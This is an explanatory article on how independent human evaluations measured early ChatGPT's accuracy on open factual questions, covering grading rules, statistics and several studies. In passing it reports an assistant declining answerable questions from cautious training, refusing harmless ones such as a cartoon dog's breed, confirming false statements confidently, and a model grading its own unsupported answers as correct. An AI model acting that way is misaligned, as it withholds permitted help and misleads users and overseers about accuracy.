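# How often ChatGPT and similar assistants answer factual questions correctly, according to independent human evaluations

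## What an accuracy rate for a chatbot measures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, also called assistants, are programs that write prose replies to typed questions and requests. Many people use them to look things up, which they used to do with search engines and reference books. Soon after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, researchers, physicians, programmers and journalists began asking it questions, grading the replies by hand and publishing accuracy rates. An accuracy rate is the share of answers that somebody judged correct under a stated rule. The published rates range from below 50% to above 80%.

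An accuracy rate measured on one kind of question may be a poor guide to another. A rate for questions about films, for example, may be of little use to a physician checking a drug dose. An independent evaluation is run by people who neither built nor sell the assistant. This removes the most obvious reason to doubt a figure, but it does not establish what the figure measures.

### ChatGPT at launch

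ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it said it had fine-tuned the chatbot (trained it further, on a narrower set of examples) from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. That model finished training in early 2022, but AIwire (2022) reported that the series was trained on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, lists 1 September 2021 as the date when the model's knowledge ends for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version that outside developers could build on. On its help page *What is ChatGPT?*, OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT had no internet connection, had limited knowledge of events after 2021 and would occasionally make up facts.

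To fine-tune ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores replies. Finally, the company adjusted ChatGPT towards replies that scored well. OpenAI acknowledged that this last stage had no "source of truth", and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. So ChatGPT wrote fluently whether or not the content was right. More than a million people signed up within five days, and Mollman's *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week* (2022) warned that it was sometimes "flat-out wrong while sounding completely confident". Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) attributed the problem to the program having no way to assess its own accuracy.

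"Early ChatGPT" here means the free assistant of late 2022 and 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had no web access. GPT-4, the stronger model released in March 2023, is referred to by name. Today's ChatGPT can search the web and cite what it finds, depending on the user's plan, according to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*. Accuracy rates for early ChatGPT therefore don't describe how assistants perform now.

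### Questions with no options to choose from

An open factual question, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", is a question about the world that the assistant answers in free text, without options to choose from. *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from three more constrained types: yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose answer the program only has to copy from a supplied passage. A machine can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but free text is harder to mark because a correct answer can take many forms.

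Lexical matching is a quick way to grade answers. It counts an answer as correct only if its text matches or contains an entry in the answer key, the list of accepted answers that comes with a question set. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, noted that if the key has "Lionel Messi", then "Leo Messi" fails an exact match. Keys also leave out good answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave the example of a question about Beijing's former name, for which the key had "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also a credible answer. Matching can also accept wrong answers, such as "it was certainly not Lionel Messi", because they contain the right string.

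So somebody has to read each answer and judge whether it is correct. People who do this, called raters, need to be careful because a wrong answer can look good. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, an earlier OpenAI model named Jack Nicholson and added convincing detail, but Kamalloo and colleagues pointed out that Nicholson won in 1976. Language models can now sometimes do the grading instead. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) concluded that recent models are very good at comparing a free-text answer with a reference answer. This helps when a reference answer exists, but a physician grading a reply to a question from her own practice may have no reference beyond what she knows.

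### The choices behind a rate

A chatbot's accuracy rate depends partly on how the questions were chosen. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built a set of 4,326 questions called SimpleQA. They worked at OpenAI, so SimpleQA is not an independent evaluation, but they documented their rules unusually clearly. Every question had to have a single answer that would not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the writer has to ask which city or which company. The writers also had to look at four replies from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A SimpleQA score therefore describes performance on questions selected for difficulty, which few people's daily questions resemble.

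The name "ChatGPT" does not identify a single model. OpenAI announced regular updates from the start, so an evaluator in January and another in June may have tested different models. The prompt, meaning everything the model receives as input, also matters. Shen and colleagues treated the system message, an instruction such as "you are a helpful assistant" that comes before the user's question, as a separate part of the prompt. OpenAI acknowledged that early ChatGPT could claim not to know something and then answer correctly after a slight rewording, and that repeating a prompt could change the outcome. An evaluator who asks each question only once cannot measure consistency, which is whether the model gives materially the same answer when asked the same question again.

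An accuracy rate also depends on how many raters there are, how expert they are, and how much they know about the answers they are grading. Kamalloo and colleagues had two people judge each answer without knowing which model had produced it or whether it came from the answer key. Both could use a search engine, and a third person settled disagreements. The raters disagreed mostly over questions that were ambiguous (the corporate tax rate in Great Britain, with no year given), called for a list, or had answers that depended on the date. Better raters would not have prevented these disagreements, because the questions themselves caused them.

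Scoring rules differ most on partial answers. Suppose a question asks for a month and a year and the reply gives only the right year. *Composition Collapse* (2026) would mark that reply incorrect. Under the definitions of Wei and colleagues, it counts as "not attempted", because it neither contains the full answer nor contradicts it. *Cortex* (2026) used SimpleQA questions with a grading instruction that lists "incomplete" among the grounds for marking an answer incorrect, so the same reply to the same question can be "not attempted" under one rule and incorrect under another. Wang and colleagues told their raters to accept "1840s" as the date of the first use of the term "social justice", but to reject one name where the question asked for four. A true answer can also be marked wrong because it isn't specific enough. *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (Zheng, Huang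 and Chang, 2023) counted "author" as an error where the shared profession of two writers was "playwright".

Some evaluators grade answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares a correct/incorrect verdict with a five-level scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Calculating an accuracy rate from such a scale requires a cut-off, the lowest score that counts as correct. The same ratings can produce different accuracy rates, because half-right answers count as correct with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with one of 0.75.

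The last choice is how to identify and count abstentions, replies in which the assistant declines to answer or says it does not know. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses an automatic rule that searches the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" or "unknown". This rule would count "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1923" as an abstention, though a human rater might well accept it as a correct answer. If an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and abstains on 20, it gets 60% of all questions right, a measure Wei and colleagues call "overall correct". Their "correct given attempted" excludes the abstentions, which gives 60 out of 80, or 75%.

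They also describe a score that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and minus p points for a wrong answer. With p at 1, the imaginary assistant averages 0.4 points a question. With p at 9, it averages minus 1.2, because the total is positive only if right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than nine to one. A user who can check the reply in seconds may reasonably pick a low p, but someone who will act on it unchecked should pick a high one. An ordinary accuracy rate sets p to zero, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know" and guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

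### Four things that go by the name of accuracy

An answer is correct if what it asserts is true. In practice, raters often check whether it matches an answer key, which usually, but not always, gives the same result. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their own questions or reference answers had problems. One question about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had two right answers, because the car had appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

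An answer is complete if it contains everything the question called for, or everything the asker needed. A reply that names one real side effect of a drug but omits the dangerous one may contain no false statements. Scales often mix completeness with correctness. On the 0-to-4 "truthfulness" scale in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), a mostly correct answer with notable omissions scores between 2 and 2.9. A reader who sees only a score of 2.5 cannot tell whether the answer contained an error or left something out.

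Whether a source supports an answer is another separate question. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) proposes an intuitive test, which is to put "according to" and the source passage in front of a statement and ask whether a hearer would agree. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the passage doesn't state his age. The paper deliberately separates support from factuality. A mistaken web page fully supports the mistake it contains. An assistant that searches the web and adds citations can therefore give a well-supported answer that is false, or a true answer with a citation that doesn't support it.

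User preference is what people say they like. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid raters score replies from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked specific errors. (Two of the three authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and supplied some of those in the test.) Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models sound either authoritative or hesitant, and compared the raters' verdicts with their own careful checks. Raters missed more of the factual errors when the reply was assertive. Raters who are asked only about correctness are open to the same influence if they don't look anything up, and early ChatGPT's even, confident prose would have made its errors especially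 easy to miss.

### Sampling error

Suppose an evaluator asks 25 questions and judges 21 answers correct, a rate of 84%. Another 25 questions from the same pool might well have produced 19 or 23 correct answers, with no change in the assistant. This chance variation is called sampling error, and a confidence interval estimates its size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that if an evaluator repeatedly drew new questions and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, which is the assistant's accuracy over the whole pool.

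The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 25), or about 0.073, which gives an interval from 70% to 98%. This method is unreliable with few questions. If all 25 answers had been correct, the standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to exactly 100%, even though 25 questions can't show that an assistant never errs. Bowyer and colleagues simulated many small evaluations, found that such intervals miss the true rate too often, and recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data.

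The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 84%, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. A true rate of 65% implies a standard error of about 0.095, which makes 65% roughly the lower limit. The upper limit is close to 94%. So 21 correct answers out of 25 are compatible with an assistant that is wrong one time in three and with one that is wrong one time in sixteen. Ten times as many questions at the same rate, 210 correct out of 250, would narrow the interval to between 79% and 88%.

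Even that interval is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same disease are not, since a model with wrong information about the disease may fail most of them together. The interval also covers only sampling error. If the pool of questions is unlike what people actually ask, or the raters are too lenient, adding questions will make the figure more precise but won't correct either problem.

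### Agreement between raters

When two raters judge the same answers, evaluators usually report how often they agreed. That percentage can mislead, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads the answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes it as the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement.

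Suppose two raters grade 100 answers, each accepts 90, and they agree on 86. By chance alone, they would both accept 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total agreement of 82%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. On a commonly used scale, this counts as "fair" agreement, although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which applies the scale to readings of shoulder fractures, notes that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

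Agreement of 86% comes out so low because the raters mostly agreed on which answers to accept but seldom on which were mistakes, and an accuracy test is meant to find mistakes. Both raters accepted 83 answers and both rejected 3. Each also rejected 7 that the other accepted. Each rater therefore judged ten answers wrong, and the other agreed about only three of them.

Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh here. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) call the effect a paradox and find that it becomes evident once one verdict makes up more than about 60% of cases. They prefer an alternative called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is about 0.83 for the same 100 answers. If each rater had accepted only half the answers, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Geijer and colleagues therefore warn against comparing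 kappa values between studies except in broad terms. It is safer to ask for the counts. In this example, each rater working alone would have reported an accuracy rate of 90%. An evaluator who required both raters to accept an answer would report 83%, and one who required only one to accept it would report 97%.

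## Search users comparing ChatGPT with Google

Surge AI, a company that pays people to write and label data for AI developers, ran one of the first large tests of ChatGPT in the chatbot's first weeks. Twitter was full of examples of ChatGPT beating Google, and Surge wanted to know whether people were posting only the best few out of thousands. Its raters judged whether ChatGPT or Google served them better, so the test did not produce an accuracy rate.

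### 500 queries from people's own search histories

Surge asked 100 of its workers to take the five most recent "informational" queries from their search histories. Each query had to be answerable with knowledge from before 2022, to allow for early ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. The workers repeated each query on Google and put it to ChatGPT, in more conversational wording if they liked, then rated and compared the results. They preferred ChatGPT on 42% of queries and Google on 40%, with no clear winner on the remaining 18%.

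Surge concluded that ChatGPT "already ties or slightly beats Google", but its data support only a tie. Raters preferred ChatGPT on about 210 queries and Google on about 200, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 6 points in Google's favour to 10 points in ChatGPT's. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 500 queries as independent when each rater supplied five. ChatGPT also received more ratings than Google at both ends of the scale, which ran from "amazing" to "horrible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT vs. Google*.

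Raters preferred ChatGPT to Google on 70% of a separate set of 100 coding queries, a margin too large to be chance. But Surge did not say where the queries came from or whether anyone ran the code, and programmers sometimes prefer wrong answers.

### What the raters rewarded

These figures measure the raters' preferences, not accuracy. The raters could have split 42 to 40 over style even if both systems had answered all 500 queries correctly, or all of them incorrectly. They also knew which system was which. Since the queries came from their own histories, many of them had probably seen Google's results before, whereas ChatGPT was a novelty.

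Some of the rater comments that Surge published have little to do with accuracy. One rater, who wanted a risotto recipe, was sure that Google "was largely accurate" but rated ChatGPT much better because it gave one clear recipe instead of a page of links and videos. Raters also liked not having to scroll past adverts. Another rater, who planned to remove a load-bearing wall, asked what beam would hold up the house. That rater eventually found a helpful answer through Google but preferred ChatGPT because it simplified the matter. Convenience matters less for this question than for a recipe, and someone who has to ask it will find it hard to notice a wrong answer.

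Other raters did catch mistakes. One asked how to cite a book in MLA format, a citation style used in the humanities, and found several errors in ChatGPT's reply. The reply put the title before the author's name and in quotation marks instead of italics. The rater liked getting an instant example but called the reply "too inaccurate to be valuable" and rated Google much better.

Another rater asked what kind of dog Brian Griffin is in the cartoon *Family Guy*. Google gave the answer, a Labrador retriever. ChatGPT declined to name a breed, saying that Brian is a fictional character, and wrongly said the breed was unclear. The rater preferred Google and added that ChatGPT had seemed "kind of rude". Anyone calculating an accuracy rate would have to decide whether to count ChatGPT's reply as an abstention or an error.

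Google could also win without answering the question. One rater wanted to know which exchange-traded fund (a basket of investments that trades like a share) had historically earned the most. ChatGPT refused to answer, and Google returned a list of top funds without identifying the best one. The rater called this a clear win for Google, although neither response would have counted as correct on an accuracy test.

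Surge's comparison counts as an independent evaluation, but the company has commercial ties to both OpenAI and Google. Its post ends with an offer to help companies train their models on human feedback. Surge AI had written 8,500 school mathematics problems for OpenAI, and its *Stellar Data* page lists work for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same page carries praise from an executive at Neeva, a small search engine that the comparison post praises for innovating faster than Google. The Reuters article *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025) names Google and OpenAI as major clients. It is hard to say which way these ties would push the result, but Surge had an obvious interest in presenting human ratings as a good way to judge AI models.

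### The same tasks for two groups

Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, gave people the same tasks and marked their answers. They recruited 112 people in the United States, of whom 95 were usable participants, with 48 randomly assigned to a chatbot and 47 to a search engine. The chatbot imitated ChatGPT and ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the search engine took its results from Google. Participants could use only their assigned tool and were told not to rely on what they already knew.

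The first task was to find the name of the first woman in space and her age at the time (Valentina Tereshkova, 26). The second was to list five websites, with links, for booking a flight between Phoenix and Cincinnati. The third was to check three statements from a news article about the 2009 United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen and supply evidence or corrections. Xu and colleagues marked each task out of 10.

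| | ChatGPT group | Google group |
|---|---|---|
| First woman in space | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| Flight-booking websites | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| Flight-booking websites, if links must lead to the right route | 5.00 | 8.88 |
| Fact-checking | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| Average of the three tasks, with the lenient rule for websites | 8.55 | 8.77 |
| Minutes taken, as participants reported them | 11.35 | 18.75 |

The overall scores were nearly equal, and the ChatGPT group took about 7 minutes less. But the scores are close only if the flight task is marked leniently. Most of the ChatGPT group's links led only to the home pages of booking sites, while Google users tended to link to flights between the two cities. Under stricter marking, the averages for the three tasks become 6.9 for ChatGPT and 8.5 for Google.

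ChatGPT did best on the simple look-up. Everyone in the ChatGPT group got full marks, while some Google users took the wrong name from an article that mentioned several women. The top search result contained the right answer, so these were reading mistakes.

The ChatGPT group did much worse at fact-checking. One statement dated the conference to 7–15 December 2009, but it ran until 18 December. ChatGPT confirmed the false dates when Xu and colleagues asked whether the statement was true, but gave the correct ones when they asked when the conference took place. People who pasted in the statement and asked whether it was true were therefore likely to get the wrong answer, and 70.8% of the ChatGPT group (34 of 48) marked it as true. On another false statement, about American emission cuts, ChatGPT gave different verdicts when the researchers repeated the same prompt, and even when its verdict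 was correct, it did not give the right percentage.

The gap in fact-checking is statistically significant, so a new group of participants would probably show a similar gap on these statements. It is less clear whether the gap would appear with other statements, because three tasks are a very small sample of questions. The 48 perfect scores on the first task all concern one question about Tereshkova, so they show only that GPT-3.5 could answer that question reliably.

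Xu and colleagues added a second experiment in a later version of the paper, in which some participants had both ChatGPT and Google. These participants' results fell between those of people with only ChatGPT and people with only Google, and they often picked the tool that suited the task.

### Satisfied users with wrong answers

The ChatGPT group rated the quality of the information at 5.90 out of 7, against 4.62 in the Google group. This rating covered only whether there was useless information, too much information, or nothing the person was looking for, so a short, false answer could score very well. The groups barely differed on a separate set of trust questions, which covered whether the answers seemed reliable (5.38 and 5.30), even though one group had done much worse at spotting false statements.

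Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) found a stronger version of this result in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, which sells both search and chatbots, asked 90 participants to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using either a GPT-3.5 tool or a conventional search engine. On four routine comparisons, the two groups did about equally well, with estimated accuracy of 95% for the GPT-3.5 tool and 92% for search. For the fifth, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, and accuracy was 47% with the tool and 93% with search. Yet both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, and users of the GPT-3.5 tool rated their experience 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for search.

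A warning can help users avoid a model's errors. In a second experiment with an older model, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the figures that the model had given a low probability. This raised accuracy on a similar trap question from 26% to between 53% and 58%, mostly because people asked again. General advice may be less effective. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, placed wrong AI answers to medical questions above a page of search results. Some participants also had a chatbot that coached them in checking sources, but it did not significantly improve their answers.

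Part of the reason is that factual errors take more work to find than other faults. When Hosking and colleagues had several people mark the same replies, agreement on the AC1 measure was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. They also showed raters some replies that belonged to a different question. The raters marked these down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although they were told to judge the facts separately. Their bad general impression of a reply evidently affected how they judged its facts.

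A good impression can be just as misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), paid raters often found models trained to imitate ChatGPT's replies as good as ChatGPT or better, but additional imitation data barely improved the models' scores on automatic tests. Similarly, in *Search Arena* (2025), a study of assistants that search the web, irrelevant citations were associated with higher user preference almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim.

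In an undated later post, Surge AI criticised LMArena, a website where visitors choose the better of two chatbot replies, and said it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it had examined. In one, the winning reply claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large. Surge could disagree with a vote for reasons other than factual errors, so the 52% isn't an error rate. Surge also sells paid ratings, which gives it a motive for criticising free ones. The objection that voters don't check facts also applies to Surge's own comparison, which did not require its raters to check anything.

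Users' preferences have some value as evidence. Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Dialogue*, had 120 people use both ChatGPT and Google for learning tasks and then gave them a quiz. Participants had a better experience with ChatGPT, and greater satisfaction was associated with fewer "unknown" answers and higher quiz scores, though the quiz was needed to show this.

### Realistic questions or verified answers

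The main advantage of Surge's method is that the raters had wanted to know the answers and knew why they were asking. One rater in Oklahoma searched for the difference between freezing rain and sleet because one can freeze on power lines. An outside grader who saw only the query might have accepted a definition that left this out. Recent queries from a search history are also harder to cherry-pick than examples on Twitter, although Surge's restriction to questions answerable with pre-2022 knowledge removed those on which early ChatGPT was weakest.

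The method lacks a verified answer to each question. Only one person judged each pair of results, so agreement between raters can't be measured, and that person had often searched because she didn't know the answer. The method can show whether a reply satisfied her, which matters for predicting whether people will switch from Google, but not how often replies were true.

Collecting real queries first and verifying the answers afterwards is slow. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, fact-checked the results of 62 queries for *ChatGPT search vs. Google*, spending about an hour on each. At that pace, Surge's 500 queries would have taken about 500 hours. The publication found that "seemingly good" and "actually good" answers often differed, even after ChatGPT had gained web search, a launch Confino (2024) reported in November 2024 in *ChatGPT releases a search engine, an opening salvo in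 a brewing war*. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by testing Chinese search engines, chatbots and AI summaries only on factual yes/no questions drawn from real searches. This keeps the questions realistic but leaves out the open factual questions that people also ask.

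## Search and trivia questions checked against an answer key

Long before ChatGPT, computer scientists collected questions with known answers to test programs that look up facts. Two of these collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, later provided the most direct evidence on how well early ChatGPT answered short open factual questions. Each comes with an answer key, which Surge's raters did not have, so a rater can check a reply without knowing the subject.

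### Real queries and quiz questions

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, paired with Wikipedia articles. Many of the queries are untidy. For example, the answer to "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" changes every week, and "list of strict nature reserve in the Philippines" isn't a question. TriviaQA takes its questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, where the writer normally has one answer in mind. Natural Questions has 307,000 training examples and TriviaQA has about 650,000 questions (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025, *DAFE*), but evaluators normally use only a few thousand questions, or a few hundred if people have to read the replies.

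Natural Questions is closer to what people ask a chatbot, but its answer keys are less reliable because someone other than the asker had to work out what each query meant. TriviaQA's questions are clearer, but fewer people need the answers to them.

### Early ChatGPT's scores in April 2023

Wang and colleagues put questions from both sets to five systems in April 2023 and judged the replies themselves. Three of the ten researchers worked for Amazon's cloud business, which sells its own AI services, and the rest were at Chinese universities. They sent each question, with no further instructions, to the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT through its developer interface, using a setting that makes replies as repeatable as possible. They typed the questions into the web pages for GPT-4 and for Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could search the web.

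The other two systems are useful for comparison. Text-davinci-003 is a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. DPR + FiD is an older kind of program that retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages and composes a short answer from them. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted by the raters and by lexical matching.

| | Natural Questions, raters | Natural Questions, matching | TriviaQA, raters | TriviaQA, matching |
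|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.0 | 57.9 | 84.45 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 82.1 |
| Bing Chat, with web search | 79.9 | 65.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| DPR + FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 81.5 | 73.5 |

GPT-4 scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on both sets. Web search made surprisingly little difference for Bing Chat, which scored within about a point of GPT-4 on each.

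One rater marked ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 and DPR + FiD, a second marked GPT-4, and a third marked Bing Chat. The second and third raters collected the replies themselves from the chatbots' web pages, so they knew which chatbot they were grading. This probably matters less than it might seem, because when another person re-marked 500 of ChatGPT's replies to Natural Questions, the two verdicts agreed 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. On TriviaQA, kappa was 0.97.

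All five systems did better on the quiz questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that trivia is closer to the general knowledge in the models' training text, and that real queries may be more complex or obscure. The quality of the questions probably contributes too, since raters agreed less often on Natural Questions and the researchers had to throw out far more of its questions.

### What lexical matching missed

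Wang and colleagues used lenient lexical matching for the chatbots, accepting a reply if it contained any answer in the key. This method still scored ChatGPT 15 points lower than the raters did on Natural Questions and 8 points lower on TriviaQA.

Matching erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. Out of 3,020 replies to Natural Questions, it rejected roughly 525 that the rater considered correct and accepted about 70 that the rater considered wrong. The rater agreed with 96% of the replies that matching accepted, but matching accepted only 76% of the replies that the rater considered correct. Even a difference in date format could cause a rejection. For the release date of the video game *Amnesia: The Dark Descent*, the key had "8 September 2010", so a reply with "September 8, 2010" failed.

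Matching also changed the systems' ranking. On Natural Questions, it put DPR + FiD slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while the rater put ChatGPT four points ahead. DPR + FiD, the older program, had learned to give short answers in the style of the key, so its correct answers were more likely to match.

Wang and colleagues also tried text-davinci-003 as a grader. It did well on DPR + FiD's short answers but badly on Bing Chat's long ones, where it agreed with the human verdict only 69.5% of the time. It also accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the answer key listed Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, a mismatch that string matching would have caught.

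### Removed questions and faulty keys

The rates in the table cover 3,020 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 of 2,000 from TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues removed the rest because the answer changes over time or the answer key was badly flawed. They dropped a question if at least two of the three raters marked it as unsuitable. "Who is the player with the most goals in the World Cup so far" was removed because its answer can change, but a question about the tallest mountain in the world was allowed. Among the flawed keys, the listed answer to a question about winds in Nigeria was "till September", and the one for the season in which a character dies in *Gossip Girl* was a single opening bracket.

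Some filtering was unavoidable because nobody can mark a reply against a bracket. But the removed questions make up 16% of the Natural Questions sample, enough to affect the result. ChatGPT got about 2,205 of the remaining 3,020 right. Its accuracy over the original 3,610 would be 61% if it had got all 590 removed questions wrong, and 77% if it had got them all right. For TriviaQA, which lost only 62 questions, the same calculation gives a range from 82% to 85%.

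The lower end of the first range is probably closer to what a person using early ChatGPT in 2023 would have experienced, because many of the removed questions were about things that had changed since the assistant's training. For example, it could not give a good answer when asked for the date of a television series' next episode.

Wang and colleagues kept answer keys that were well formed but factually wrong, and told raters to judge by them anyway. One error they list is the key "film" for the question "was star wars a book or a movie first?", since the novelisation came out first. A chatbot that correctly said "book" would be marked wrong. They do not say how many such keys remained.

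The rater marked other true answers wrong because the key was based on a different reading of the question. One question about a novel was "where do the greasers live in the outsiders?" ChatGPT replied that they live on the East Side of town, which the rater marked wrong because the key had "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Bing Chat mentioned both Tulsa and the East Side and was marked correct.

Some rules favoured the chatbots. If a reply opened with a direct answer and then explained it, the rater judged only the direct answer. A correct name followed by three sentences of invented biography would count as correct, so the 73.0% does not account for false information in the explanations.

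### A ten-point discrepancy

Sampling error on 3,020 questions is only about 1.6 points either way. A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues report, without explanation, two different human-graded scores for ChatGPT on Natural Questions. The score is 73.0 in their main results but 63.0 in the "Human" row of a later table comparing human and automatic graders. For TriviaQA, the two scores are 84.45 and 76.7.

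The "Human" row in that later table could be a copying error, since 63.0 is also the score that the automatic GPT-3.5 grader gave ChatGPT, and 76.7 is also ChatGPT's lexical matching score on TriviaQA. The row may instead come from the smaller sample of 500 re-marked replies, because the figures for that sample fit together only if the first rater had accepted about 64% of the replies and the second about 63%.

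Even then, the gap would be hard to explain, because a random sample of 500 would almost never come out nine points below the full set. Wang and colleagues also sorted the faults in each system's replies into types, which gives a third figure. For ChatGPT, the types add up to 35.6% of all replies, leaving 64.4% correct. The same calculation for text-davinci-003 and DPR + FiD gives figures within a point of their main results.

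However, the lexical matching figures for the full set are consistent with 73.0%, not 63.0%. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which is right, so it is safer to read 73.0% as "somewhere between 63% and 73%". If the lower figure is right, ChatGPT did worse than DPR + FiD.

### The same questions with blinded raters

Kamalloo and colleagues drew a random, unfiltered sample of 301 questions from the same 3,610. They collected answers from 12 systems, ten that searched Wikipedia and two versions of text-davinci-003. Many of the answers were identical, which left 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged every pair blind, with access to a search engine, and disagreed on 202 (13.6%), for a kappa of 0.73.

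This study's automatic score was exact match, the strictest form of lexical matching, which counts a reply as correct only if the whole reply matches an entry in the answer key, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Text-davinci-003 scored 12.6% on exact match, the lowest of the 12 systems, but the raters gave it 71.4%, which tied it for fourth place.

Most of the 59-point rise comes from the length of the replies, so it is weaker evidence against automatic scoring than its size suggests. If the key has "1995", then "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" fails an exact match, although Wang and colleagues' rule would accept it. With that rule, the same model scored 50.7% in their test. Kamalloo and colleagues also put 64 sample questions and answers in front of each question. The model copied the samples' short style, and its exact match score rose from 12.6% to 33.9%. The raters'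 figure rose much less, from 71.4% to 75.8%.

The researchers then examined the 493 answers, from all 12 systems, that the raters had accepted but exact match had rejected. Half gave the key's answer in different words. About a fifth were replies to questions with more good answers than the key could list, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. Another 15% were either more specific or less specific than the key, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Ambiguous questions and wrong keys accounted for 14%. One key, for example, gave the largest ethnic group in Mexico as the K'iche', a Maya people, instead of mestizos.

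The raters rejected 86 of text-davinci-003's answers, and Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of these contained content no source supports. When the model graded its own answers, it accepted 30 of the 47, which helped raise its score to 77.1%. GPT-4 accepted only 9. In early 2023, string matching greatly understated the model's accuracy, and grading by a language model could overstate it.

The choice of questions also made a large difference here. The researchers repeated the test on 444 questions from a 2002 competition, after earlier researchers had removed the ambiguous and outdated ones. Text-davinci-003 got about 90% of them right. A program from the original competition had scored 88.1%, though it could search the relevant news articles.

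### Why the same model got 65.5% and 71.4%

Kamalloo and colleagues' raters marked 71.4% of text-davinci-003's answers correct, while Wang and colleagues' raters marked 65.5% correct, although both studies drew questions from the same pool. Chance could account for much of the difference. With Kamalloo and colleagues' sample of 301 questions, the 95% interval around 71.4% runs from about 66% to 76%, so 65.5% is only just outside it. The sample also seems to have been slightly easier than the full pool of 3,610 questions. Ten of the 12 systems had a higher exact match score on the sample, and the average difference was 1.4 points.

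The grading rules probably also raised Kamalloo and colleagues' figure. Their raters saw only the question and an answer and decided whether the answer was true, while Wang and colleagues' raters had to follow the key even when it was wrong. A model that said "mestizos" would get the point from Kamalloo's raters but could lose it under Wang's rule. Kamalloo's raters were also more generous with lists and ambiguous queries, where they accepted any reasonable reading.

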